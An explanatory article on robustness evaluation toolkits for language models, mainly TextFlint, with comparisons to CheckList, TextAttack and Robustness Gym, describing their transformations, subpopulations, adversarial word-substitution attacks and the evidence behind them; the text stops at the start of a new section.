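# Robustness evaluation toolkits for language models: how TextFlint and similar tools work and what they measure

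## What does a robustness evaluation toolkit do?

A robustness evaluation toolkit is software that alters the texts in an existing test set, or selects a subset of them, and measures how a language model's results change. Robustness is how well the model maintains its performance when the input changes in ways it should be able to handle. A model can handle typing errors but fail on reworded questions, so a claim of robustness is incomplete without the kind of change it covers.

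*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented one of the larger toolkits, built at Fudan University for 12 language tasks in English and Chinese. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) still lists TextFlint among the tools it compares with its own.

A task, in this field, is a kind of problem with its own form of answer. Seven of them recur in work on robustness:

- Sentiment analysis means deciding whether a text expresses a positive, negative or neutral opinion.
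- Aspect-based sentiment analysis is the same decision about one thing that the text mentions, such as the burgers in a review that also covers the fries.
- Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and sorting them into categories such as person, place and organisation.
- Natural language inference starts from two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction).
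- Reading comprehension means answering questions about a passage, often by marking the words in it that hold the answer.
- Chinese word segmentation means dividing a Chinese sentence, which has no spaces, into words.
- Multiple-choice question answering means picking the best answer from a list of choices.

### The held-out test set and its blind spots

Researchers usually score a model on such a task by randomly splitting a collection of texts into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back. Each test item has a gold label, the answer that counts as correct, and accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the label. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that this score is a valid estimate of accuracy on further data from the same source as long as the model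 is independent of the held-out data.

A model that does well on test data from the same source as its training data may still fail on text from a different source. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were moved it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and not what they looked like. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets could not have exposed this, because both sets would contain the same accidental regularities. Geirhos and colleagues use the word "shortcut"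 for a rule like this, which succeeds on familiar data but fails on data that differ systematically.

Language test sets also contain shortcuts. Much of the data for natural language inference came from paid online workers, who received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI, a widely used test set on which always choosing the most common label would score 34%. The workers' wording contained clues to the label, since they often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues then retrained three models that used both the premise and the hypothesis. The best scored 93% on the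 items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 73% on the others. Some of that gap may come from items that are harder for any reader, but its size suggests that the model was using the clues too.

Later models still have this problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current language models rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject area. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative, and it did not examine reasoning models. For reading comprehension, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) describes models that favour answers that share words with the question or have a particular length.

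Models can also guess answers to multiple-choice tests from the choices alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, which has ten choices per question about an image, without showing the image or the question. The paper acknowledges that a model that can guess this way does not necessarily do so when it sees the question. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) add that some of this guessing is less of a concern, because a model may infer the question from the choices and then answer it, which is closer to the intended skill than picking the choice that differs from the rest.

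A separate problem arises when researchers score a model, adjust it in light of the score and score it again on the same test set. The model is then no longer independent of the test set, and the score may overstate what it can do. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites competitions run by Kaggle, in which entrants submit models against one fixed test set and the organisers finally score the best entries on an unused one. Comparing the two scores often shows that entries had adapted to the reused set.

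Gui and colleagues begin their case for TextFlint with the problem of models adapting to reused test sets, but the evidence for this in language tests is weaker than its place in their argument suggests. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) built new test sets for SQuAD, a widely used reading comprehension test, and found no evidence that models had adapted to the original set through reuse. All the models still scored lower on the new sets, and the size of the drop depended strongly on where the texts came from. Human readers' scores fell much less. On SQuAD, at least, sensitivity to the source of the texts seems to be a more serious weakness than adaptation to the test set.

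Large language models are also harder to evaluate because they train on text from the web, where many test items appear. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, on public web pages. The true share may well be higher, since their automatic search tended to miss items that human annotators could find. Models tended to score higher on the items the search flagged.

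New test data would address much of this, but collecting and labelling it costs money, and a new collection differs from the old one in topic, style and difficulty at once. A toolkit reuses the old items with their gold labels and changes one thing the tester has chosen. If the results fall, that change is the likely cause.

### One review in three versions

Gui and colleagues use a one-line restaurant review as an example. The task is aspect-based sentiment analysis, and the aspect is the burgers.

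| Version | Text | Correct answer for the burgers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries | Positive |
| With typing errors | Tatsy burgers, and crsipy fries | Positive |
| With the opinion reversed | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries | Negative |

Suppose a model answers "positive" to the original. That is correct, and an ordinary test would stop there.

If the model answers "negative" to the misspelt version, the item has flipped, meaning its result has changed from correct to wrong, although any human reader would still take the review as praise. The model probably depended on the exact spelling of "tasty". If it answers "positive" to the misspelt version and "negative" to the reversed one, it has got all three versions right, which is consistent with it having used the words about the burgers.

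The most instructive failure is answering "positive" all three times. The typing errors did no harm, but the model missed the complaint about the burgers. It may have applied the praise for the fries to the burgers, or it may answer "positive" to nearly every restaurant review. A further alteration, "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", can separate these explanations. The correct answer for the burgers is still positive, but a model relying on the description of the fries would now tend to answer "negative", while one that habitually answers "positive" would still do so.

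One review proves very little, so a toolkit repeats the procedure over hundreds or thousands of items. The basic measure is the drop, the score on the original texts minus the score on their altered versions. If a model gets 90 of 100 original reviews right and 81 of the misspelt versions, its drop is nine percentage points.

### When the answer should stay and when it should change

The misspelt review is a meaning-preserving change, which means the correct answer should stay the same. The reversed review is an answer-changing test, where the correct answer is different and the model's answer should change to match. A fair assessment needs both, because a program that answered "positive" to everything would show no drop in score however many typing errors were added. Only an answer-changing test would show that it was ignoring the text.

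*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a toolkit that makes a similar division. In its invariance tests, the prediction should not change when, for instance, one place name replaces another in a tweet about an airline. In its directional expectation tests, the tester specifies which way the prediction should move. For example, adding "You are lame." to such a tweet should not make the model's estimate of its sentiment more positive. A directional test is looser than a reversal because it does not always specify the new answer, but it can do without gold labels because the tester compares two predictions with each other.

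The term "meaning-preserving" is slightly misleading, because such a change must preserve the correct answer to the task but can alter what the text says. Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving if the gold answer stays the same and the text still contains the information needed to reach it. By that standard, changing "John lives in Ireland" to "John doesn't live in Ireland" is meaning-preserving for named entity recognition, because John is still a person and Ireland is still a place. In natural language inference, the same edit could turn an entailment into a contradiction.

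A robustness test is useful only if the altered text is valid, meaning that it is readable and its gold label is still correct. A program that swaps letters at random will eventually turn "fries" into "fires". If the model then makes an error on a sentence about "crispy fires", the test may be at fault.

### Three ways of probing a model

Toolkits use three methods to find weaknesses, and TextFlint contains all of them.

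A transformation is a rule or program that alters a test text without using the model under test, so a tester can make the altered texts once and give the same set to any number of models. Some transformations are universal, meaning they can be used on most language tasks, as typing errors can. Others are task-specific, such as reversing the opinion about the burgers, which makes sense only when the text contains an opinion.

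A subpopulation is a part of the unaltered test set that the tester selects by some property, such as the longest fifth of the texts or all the texts that contain a negation. Gururangan and colleagues in effect used one when they scored models separately on the items that their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. Since nobody edits the texts, the method cannot damage them or their labels. Its disadvantage is that it compares scores on different items. A lower score on long texts does not prove that length caused the errors, because those texts may pose harder questions.

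An adversarial attack searches for a change to a text that makes a particular model fail. The attacking program tries a change, such as replacing one word with a synonym, and uses the model's output scores to choose the next one. It stops when the model's answer changes or there are no more changes to try. The altered texts are therefore tailored to that model.

Scores from transformations and attacks also measure different things. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness with a three-term formula: the model's error on the original text, its error on the altered text, and the distance between the two results. The formula is evaluated at the most damaging alteration within an allowed set. An attack tries to find that worst case, while a transformation that adds random typing errors is closer to measuring an ordinary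 case. A model can therefore do well on the transformation and badly under the attack.

### What the toolkits leave out

A robustness toolkit measures whether a model's answers agree with gold labels or with each other, not whether the model is truthful. A model that gives the same false answer to every version of a question shows no drop in score. Romanou and colleagues alter TruthfulQA, among other test sets, but their results on it measure how steady a model's score remains when a question's wording or layout changes, rather than how truthful the model is. A gold label that was wrong in the original test set usually stays wrong in each altered copy.

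A toolkit also does not establish that a model is safe. Restaurant reviews, even with misspellings added, contain no dangerous requests, so testing a model on them does not show whether it would refuse such requests. Some transformations test for fairness, for example by replacing men's names with women's, but they detect unequal treatment only where it changes the model's result on the task being tested.

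Publications define "robustness" differently, so a high score in one may have little to do with a high score in another. Zhang and colleagues extend the term to hallucination (the production of false or unfounded statements), toxic prompts and a model's ability to recognise what it does not know. Ribeiro and colleagues use it more narrowly than most. In CheckList, they list robustness to typing errors and irrelevant additions as one of ten capabilities, separate from understanding negation and following the order of events.

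### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

Ribeiro and colleagues name several forerunners of the general toolkits, including work on noisy input by Belinkov and Bisk (2018) and by Rychalska and colleagues (2019), and on interactive error analysis by Wu and colleagues (2019). The years in the table are publication years.

| Year | Tools and forerunners |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Belinkov and Bisk |
| 2019 | Rychalska and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
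| 2020 | CheckList; TextAttack |
| 2021 | TextFlint |
| 2024 | PromptBench; POSIX; ProSA |
| 2025 | DOVE |
| 2026 | Brittlebench; perturber |

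## How does TextFlint turn a dataset into altered test sets?

TextFlint reads a file of labelled texts and a file of settings, and writes altered copies alongside the originals. Gui and colleagues organise the software in three layers. The input layer loads the data, the settings and the model under test. The generation layer alters or selects texts. The report layer compares the model's results on the original texts with its results on the altered or selected ones.

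TextFlint's installation page, *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*, illustrates the process with a sentiment analysis dataset of two items. The gold label is "positive" for "Titanic is my favorite movie." and "negative" for "I don't like the actor Tim Hill".

### Loading the data and the model

Test items differ by task. A sentiment item is one text with one label, an inference item has two sentences, and an item for named entity recognition has a label for every word. TextFlint converts each item into an object called a Sample, which stores the item's parts in separate fields. A Sample can also use the open-source library spaCy to split its text into words, mark their parts of speech and work out the grammatical links between them.

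The Sample also contains the basic editing operations, such as replacing a name, from which programmers build transformations. If a five-word name replaces a one-word name, the Sample extends the label to cover all five words, so programmers don't have to handle this again in each new transformation.

A second object, the Dataset, holds all the Samples. It loads, checks and saves them as JSON or CSV files, and can download public test sets from the Hugging Face library.

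FlintModel wraps the model under test. The tester writes a short piece of code that passes texts to the model and returns its answers in the format TextFlint expects, so the model can come from any programming framework. Testers who only want the transformed texts don't need the wrapper, but adversarial attacks and the final report require it.

### What a configuration file specifies

The settings are in a configuration file. Gui and colleagues give an example for TextCNN, a small neural network that classifies texts.

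| Setting | Value in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| task | SA | Selects sentiment analysis |
| out_dir | ./DATA/ | Names the folder for the original and altered texts |
| flint_model | ./textcnn_model.py | Points to the file that holds the wrapped model |
| trans_methods | Ocr, and [InsertAdv, SwapNamedEnt] | Lists the transformations to run |
| trans_config | Ocr: trans_p = 0.3 | Sets how much of each text Ocr alters |

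Ocr imitates the errors of software that reads text from images. Here TextFlint applies it alone to the original texts, at a rate of 0.3 instead of the documented default of 0.2. The square brackets around InsertAdv and SwapNamedEnt combine them into a pipeline, so TextFlint first inserts an adverb and then swaps the names in the result. These entries therefore produce two altered sets. If the model does badly on the pipeline's set, the tester cannot tell which change was responsible without running each one separately.

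Gui and colleagues describe the pipeline's two transformations as task-specific, but TextFlint's catalogue lists both as universal. The catalogue's classification fits better, since sentences in almost any task can contain verbs and names.

By default, TextFlint applies every single transformation available for the task. Its documentation also gives defaults of one altered version per item and a fixed random seed, so a second run on the same data should produce the same texts.

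The Keyboard transformation, which imitates typing errors, changes the two film items to "Titanic is my favorite m0vie." and "I don't likR the actor Tim Hill". TextFlint saves the altered items in trans_Keyboard_2.json and the originals in ori_Keyboard_2.json. The 2 is the number of items the transformation was able to alter, and an ID number links each altered text to its original. The gold labels are the same in both files.

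The paired files are needed because most transformations can alter only some of the items. In the same example, the files for SwapNamedEnt hold one item each. On a set of restaurant reviews, Gui and colleagues obtained 847 altered items from two transformations and 582 from a third. A fair comparison for the third has to use the originals of those 582 items, not the whole test set.

### Subpopulations, attacks and the Validator

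The generation layer also selects subpopulations, of which TextFlint has four kinds:

- the shortest or longest fifth of the texts
- the fifth that a language model finds most or least predictable
- texts that contain negations, or texts that contain question words
- texts whose gendered words are all male, or all female

TextFlint selects groups of examples without using the model being tested, so the tester learns whether a group is difficult only after scoring the model on it. Gui and colleagues describe the purpose of the selection as finding the part of a dataset on which the model performs poorly.

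For adversarial attacks, TextFlint supplies 16 recipes built on TextAttack, a separate toolkit. Each recipe defines what counts as a successful attack, which changes the program may make and how it searches among them. Gui and colleagues illustrate an attack with the premise "Some rooms have balconies" and the hypothesis "All of the rooms have balconies". The attack changes "Some" to "Many", and the answer changes from contradiction to neutral. The example is debatable because "some rooms" does not strictly rule out all of them, so neutral is arguably the right answer to both versions.

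Altered texts can then pass through the Validator, which offers five measurements:

- how predictable the altered text is to GPT-2, a language model from 2019
- the share of words that differ from the original
- the edit distance, which counts the single-character edits between the two versions
- the similarity in meaning between the two versions, as a separate language model estimates it
- BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words

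TextFlint can discard texts that score badly, but none of the five measurements checks the gold label. In the published code, the list of validation methods is empty by default, so testers who want this filter have to specify the measurements themselves.

### The report

In the report layer, an analyser collects the model's results on the altered texts, the attacks and the subpopulations, and a report generator turns them into charts and tables in PDF or LaTeX. For the language model BERT, one chart summarises the results by linguistic category, another groups the individual transformations under those categories, and a bar chart gives details for each. BERT did poorly on several kinds of misspelling, so Gui and colleagues suggested placing a spelling corrector in front of the model.

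TextFlint can alter training data in the same way, so developers can retrain a model on the kinds of text it handled badly.

### Changing characters

Typos makes one random edit inside a word by replacing, inserting or deleting a letter, or by swapping letters, so "Ireland" can become "Irland". The code leaves the first and last letters unchanged, which keeps most words recognisable, though a swap can still produce a different real word. When Typos replaces a character, it uses another of the same type, such as a capital for a capital or a digit for a digit. The default rate is 0.3, with a minimum of one and a maximum of ten. In the code's comments, these limits are numbers of characters, but the code passes them to a shared routine where, according to TextFlint's documentation, they are numbers of words.

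Keyboard replaces a character in a word with one from a neighbouring key, as in "worf" for "word", using a table that lists each key's neighbours. Both errors in the film items come from this table, because 0 is next to o on the keyboard and r is next to e. The R in "likR" is a capital because TextFlint's code allows upper-case neighbours by default. Keyboard skips words of fewer than four letters and changes one character per word. An example in the paper, "amviguius" for "ambiguous", does not match the published code because it has two errors. The built-in table covers English, and users have to supply their own for other languages.

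Ocr replaces characters with others that look similar, so "like" becomes "l1ke" and "cat" becomes "ca+". nlpaug, a separate library for altering text, does this with a fixed table of look-alike characters. SpellingError replaces whole words with common misspellings from a dictionary, such as "difinately" for "definitely".

On most tasks, none of these changes should alter the gold label. In reading comprehension, however, if the error falls inside the answer, the text the model should return changes too.

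### Changing words and sentences

SwapSyn replaces words with synonyms, for example changing "He loves NLP" to "He likes NLP". One version looks up the synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It takes the part of speech into account, so it can treat "book" as a noun in "read a book" and as a verb in "book a table". Its default rate is 0.1, a third of the rate for Typos.

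The other version uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them in large collections of text. It replaces a word with one that has similar numbers. The replacement is often a synonym, but words with opposite meanings also appear in similar contexts, so this method offers less protection against accidentally reversing a sentence's meaning.

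SwapAnt deliberately reverses meaning by replacing words with their antonyms. "The soup was hot" might become "The soup was cold". The new word is still an adjective and the sentence structure is the same, so the gold labels remain correct for part-of-speech tagging (labeling each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on), analysis of grammatical structure and named entity recognition. In sentiment analysis, the same swap can turn praise into criticism but leave the old label in place. A tester therefore cannot use SwapAnt on every task, even though it is in the universal group.

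MLMSuggestion uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. TextFlint removes part of a sentence, uses the model to predict replacements and keeps those of the same grammatical type. In an example from Gui and colleagues, TextFlint removes "history lesson" from "This is a good history lesson", and the model predicts "story", "data set" and "for you". TextFlint keeps the first two, producing sentences such as "This is a good story", and discards "for you" because it is not a noun phrase. The new sentence is still positive, so the sentiment label holds, but it is no longer about a lesson, so the answer to a question about its topic might change.

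SwapNamedEnt replaces a name with another from the same category. It could change "Lionel Messi plays for Argentina" to "Tim Hill plays for Ireland". A separate program finds the names and sorts them into people, locations and organisations, so its errors can produce odd sentences. Changing a name usually doesn't affect the sentiment of a review, but a question such as "Who plays for Argentina?" would need a new answer, or might have none.

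InsertAdv puts an adverb before a verb, so "He loves NLP" could become "He quietly loves NLP". Gui and colleagues justify this by treating the adverb as an adjunct, a part of a sentence that can be added or removed without damaging its structure. But some adverbs can change the meaning. For example, "He barely loves NLP" no longer expresses a positive opinion.

Back-translation alters the whole sentence by using a translation program to translate it into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase. "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" might become "Delicious burgers and crunchy chips". The label for the whole review carries over easily, but labels for individual words are hard to transfer because the number and order of the words may have changed.

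### Transformations for a single task

Task-specific transformations use information found in only one kind of item, such as the aspect under review or the question paired with a passage. The table's examples for AddDiff, CrossCategory, NumWord and AddSentDiverse are illustrations in the style of the tool.

| Transformation | Original | Altered version | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
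| RevTgt | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries | Changes to negative for the burgers |
| RevNon | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries | Stays positive for the burgers |
| AddDiff | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries, but slow service | Stays positive for the burgers |
| CrossCategory | Smith arrived on Monday | Washington arrived on Monday | The name is still a person |
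| OOV | I love NLP | I love NlP | The name keeps its category |
| SwapLonger | USTC | University of Science and Technology of China | Still an organisation, now several words long |
| NumWord | Tom has 3 sisters / Tom has 3 sisters | Tom has 3 sisters / Tom has 2 sisters | Probably changes to contradiction |
| Overlap | None | The judges heard the actors resigned / The judges heard the actors | Not an entailment |
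| AddSentDiverse | Heig was born in Shanghai | Heig was born in Shanghai. Tom was born in Beijing | Stays "Shanghai" for "Where was Heig born?" |

The three transformations for aspect-based sentiment analysis require information about which opinion belongs to which aspect. RevTgt reverses the opinion about the target aspect, and RevNon reverses opinions about the others. Both change "and" to "but" so that the sentence still reads naturally. AddDiff keeps the existing opinions and adds a new aspect with the opposite sentiment. (TextFlint's catalogue swaps the descriptions of RevNon and AddDiff.) None of the three suits ordinary sentiment analysis, because a sentence like "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" has no clear overall label.

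RevNon produced 582 altered reviews, while the other two transformations produced 847 each. RevNon probably produced fewer because it needs a review with at least two aspects, while RevTgt needs only one.

CrossCategory, OOV and SwapLonger sound like three different procedures, but in TextFlint's code they are one routine with three lists of replacement names. The routine goes through the names of people, organisations and locations in a text, removes the original name from the list if it is there, and draws a random replacement with the same gold label. The lists differ in the difficulty they pose:

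- CrossCategory uses names that can belong to several categories, such as "Washington", so the model has to use the rest of the sentence to choose.
- OOV, short for "out of vocabulary", uses names that the model is unlikely to have seen in training.
- SwapLonger uses long names, which test whether the model can find where a name begins and ends.

The code and the paper differ on two of these. Gui and colleagues describe SwapLonger as expanding abbreviations, as in the USTC example, but the code can replace USTC with any long organisation name on its list. They describe CrossCategory as swapping in names from a different category, so that "I love NLP" becomes "I love Shanghai", but the code draws only from names listed under the original label. The code's version of CrossCategory is a better test because the gold label may still be correct.

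Swapping names this way is most useful for named entity recognition. A name in a film review usually has little to do with the verdict, so swapping it would mostly produce new versions that are just as easy to classify.

For natural language inference, NumWord replaces a number in a sentence pair with a different one. Gui and colleagues do not state which gold label the altered pair receives. Contradiction is the natural choice for the pair in the table, although in strict logic a man with three sisters also has two. SwapNum, one of the universal transformations, is a version of the same operation that leaves the labels unchanged. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, changing a number's value does not change its tag.

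Overlap fills in templates to create new sentence pairs rather than altering existing ones. In each pair, the hypothesis repeats most of the premise but does not follow from it. A model that has learned to answer "entailment" whenever two sentences share many words will wrongly give that answer for a hypothesis such as "The judges heard the actors". The template determines the relation between the sentences, and therefore the gold label. Because the new pairs have no original versions to compare with, Overlap gives a score but cannot measure a drop in performance.

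AddSentDiverse adds a distracting sentence to a reading comprehension passage. It changes the question, invents a false answer to the changed question and combines the two into a statement. The statement resembles the correct answer but is about somebody else. The original question and its gold answer stay the same. This transformation applies only to reading comprehension because it needs a question to imitate.

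Some changes destroy a sentence's meaning but leave it usable for one task. SwapMultiPOS replaces words with others that can serve as more than one part of speech, turning "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". A reader who doesn't know the word "imponderable" can still tell from its position that it is a noun, so Gui and colleagues use this change only for part-of-speech tagging.

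### How the linguistic scheme sorts them

TextFlint sorts its transformations by the area of linguistics that inspired them, and adds one group that comes from the behaviour of models.

| Group | What the transformation changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | The form of a word | Tense: "He is studying NLP" becomes "He has studied NLP" |
| Paradigmatic relation | A word, for another that could fill the same place | SwapSyn: "loves" becomes "likes" |
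| Syntax | A phrase, or an optional part of the sentence | InsertClause: "He loves NLP" becomes "He, who was born in China, loves NLP" |
| Pragmatics | How the text works as communication | TwitterType: "I love NLP" becomes "@Smith I love NLP", followed by a link |
| Model-related | A feature on which models are known to rely | Overlap: a hypothesis that repeats most of the premise |

TextFlint classes misspellings as morphology because they damage a word's form but not its meaning. Most of the pragmatics group is based on the maxims of the philosopher H. Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation usually give the right amount of information, say what they believe to be true, keep to the point and express themselves clearly. TextFlint deliberately breaks these maxims. For instance, AddSum inserts a Wikipedia summary after a film's title, which gives more information than the review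 needs. The pragmatics group also includes Prejudice, which replaces men's names with women's or place names from one region with those from another.

The scheme helps testers cover many types of change, but its categories are not clearly separated. The paper's diagram lists SwapSyn with the synonyms, under paradigmatic relation, while the text of the shorter conference version gives the WordNet form of SwapSyn as an example of a syntactic transformation. The group names are also easy to over-interpret in a report. A model may score low on pragmatics only because a user name and a link caused errors, which is a real weakness but has little to do with understanding conversation.

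Gui and colleagues also classify transformations by the size of the unit they change. Typos changes characters, SwapSyn changes words and back-translation changes sentences. This classification is simpler to apply than the first, but it groups SwapSyn, which preserves meaning, with SwapAnt, which reverses it.

### The size of the toolkit and the state of its code

Gui and colleagues count 20 universal and 60 task-specific transformations for 12 tasks. They applied these to 24 datasets and generated 6,903 altered test sets. Applying each transformation once to every dataset would yield at most 1,920 sets, so most of the total must come from combining transformations or rerunning them with different settings.

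The installation page has a somewhat smaller catalogue, with all 20 universal transformations but only 50 task-specific ones, for 11 tasks. The figure of 12 tasks may include the universal group, because TextFlint's documentation lists 12 generators (the components that produce the altered texts), one of which is for universal transformations. TextFlint's later project page lists 13 tasks and 8 subpopulations, which are the four kinds of subpopulation with two settings each.

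TextFlint's code is free to use and modify under the GPL-3.0 licence, but its maintainers seem to have stopped working on it. A repository listing from 5 March 2025 shows that the last change was on 27 September 2022. It also shows six open issues and 643 users who had bookmarked the project.

TextFlint may still run although the project is idle, but it depends on software that continues to change, including spaCy and TextAttack. Keyboard and the three name-swapping transformations also download their tables and lists when a user doesn't have them, and would fail if those files were no longer online. Gui and colleagues also published the altered test sets for download, so a tester who has a copy can use them on a current model without running the old code.

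## How do other toolkits produce their tests?

TextFlint starts from items that already have gold labels, and it can alter most of them without running the model under test. CheckList instead helps a tester write new items, TextAttack searches for a change that makes one particular model fail, and the newest tools alter the prompts that language models receive.

### Writing new items from templates

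CheckList borrows a method from software engineering, in which testers judge a program by its outputs and ignore its code. Ribeiro and colleagues arrange the tests in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation or names, and each column is one of three types of test. The invariance and directional expectation tests alter existing texts, while minimum functionality tests are sets of simple items that each target one behaviour.

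Testers can write these simple items with a template. For negation in sentiment analysis, the template might be "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tester lists words for each slot, and CheckList produces every combination. Two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service") give twelve sentences, including "I didn't love the food." All twelve are negative, so the tester sets the gold label once for the whole template.

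CheckList can also suggest words for a slot, using the masked language model RoBERTa. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester then sorts them into positive, negative and neutral lists. Putting "regret" in the positive list would give the wrong label to every sentence that used it.

Each test yields a failure rate, the share of its items on which the model does not behave as expected. In the invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues count a failure only if the answer changes and the model's probability moves by more than 0.1, so a tiny shift does not count as a failure when the model gave two answers nearly equal probability.

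Some directional tests specify the new answer exactly. For example, one task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but changing "England" to "Turkey" in only the second question changes the correct answer to "not duplicates".

To find out whether the method helps testers, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with some experience of language technology and gave them two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. One group of six received no guidance, another received the list of capabilities, and the third received both the list and the template tools. The table shows the average per person.

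| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or more out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the number of test items by about 40 but added less than one serious bug per person, which could be chance with groups this small. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a separate rater who had written no tests arrived at nearly the same totals. Everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study does not show whether the other two test types help.

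Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, including one for implied negation, as in "I wish it was good", and had time to implement about 20. They found many bugs they had not known about, which is encouraging because the model had already been tested extensively. However, there was no comparison group, the researchers helped write the code, and the paper's first author worked at Microsoft Research.

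### Searching for a change that defeats one model

Researchers had published many adversarial attacks by 2020, but each had its own code, and they often tried them on different models and data. In *TextAttack* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues split an attack into four interchangeable parts:

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, for example by checking whether the model now gives a wrong label.
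- The constraints reject altered texts that are ungrammatical or too far from the original.
- The transformation lists possible changes to a text.
- The search method chooses which changes to try, using the model's outputs.

Morris and colleagues illustrate this with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The model under attack is a BERT sentiment classifier, which rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. The search runs roughly as follows, with the intermediate candidates supplied here for illustration:

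1. The search method ranks the words by importance. It can do this by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the model's score for "positive" falls. A constraint protects very common words, so "by" and "the" stay as they are.
2. If "perfect" ranks first, the transformation looks for words with similar embeddings. It uses embeddings that researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. The candidates might include "spotless", "flawless" and "perfectly".
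3. The constraints remove unsuitable candidates. "Perfectly" fails because it is an adverb. The others must be close enough to "perfect", and the whole sentence must stay similar in meaning according to a separate language model.
4. The attack gives the remaining sentences to the classifier. "Spotless performance by the actor" comes back as negative with 100% confidence, so the goal function registers a success and the search stops.
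5. If no candidate had changed the answer, the search would have kept the most damaging one and gone on to the next word, perhaps "performance". The attack fails if it runs out of words.

Ranking the words in the first step makes the attack much stronger. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, describes a version that chose words at random instead. BERT's accuracy under that version was more than 45% higher than under the full attack on all three test sets. The third step checks similarity because embeddings also suggest words that are not true synonyms.

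TextFooler is one of TextAttack's 16 recipes. Because a recipe's parts are interchangeable, a researcher could attack a translation program by keeping TextFooler's search, transformation and constraints and writing a new goal function.

An attack result is hard to interpret without the name of the attack. Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier that scored 77% on unaltered text. Its accuracy fell to 65% under the HotFlip attack, to 23% under DeepWordBug, which edits characters, and to 2% under TextFooler. Some searches are also slow because they query the model repeatedly. The two slowest methods, which evolve populations of altered texts, took more than four days to attack 1,000 film reviews.

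### One format for four kinds of test

In 2020, combining attacks with subpopulations or templates usually required several tools, each with its own format. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common unit, the slice, which is any collection of items used to score a model. A slice can come from a subpopulation, a transformation, an attack or a ready-made test set.

To check a natural language inference model for gender bias, a tester might use a short command to select all SNLI items whose hypothesis contains "her" or "she". These items form one slice. Other slices might contain SNLI items with keyboard errors from nlpaug, items altered by a TextAttack recipe, and an existing test set such as HANS, which tests whether a model relies on words shared by the two sentences in a pair. One report then lists the model's accuracy on every slice.

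Robustness Gym produces its tests in two stages. It first computes and stores information about each item, such as the parts of speech of its words. Components called SliceBuilders then use this information to build slices, which are sets of selected or altered items. Because the information is stored, the slow processing runs only once. A TestBench holds the finished slices and records the source of each one and the steps that produced it, so that another team can repeat the test.

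Goel and colleagues also recommend that teams with little computing power start with subpopulations, because testers can reuse answers the model has already given. Attacks are a poor choice for such teams, but they make sense when a team is worried about malicious users, such as spammers trying to get past a filter.

The main trial of the toolkit was a three-hour session with a member of Salesforce's sentiment analysis team. The team was most concerned about bias, but its model did no worse than average on texts containing any of nine identity-related words. The model performed up to 18% worse on some topics, 6% worse on texts with typing errors and on paraphrased texts, and 5% worse on a public dataset from another source.

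The session covered 172 subpopulations, of which 12 showed a marked decline. Among that many groups, a few will probably score low by chance, especially the smaller ones, so the weak topics are better treated as leads to check on fresh data. The session is also weak evidence of how easy the toolkit is to use. The team member gave it full marks for this, but one of its developers operated it throughout.

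### Pooling transformations from many contributors

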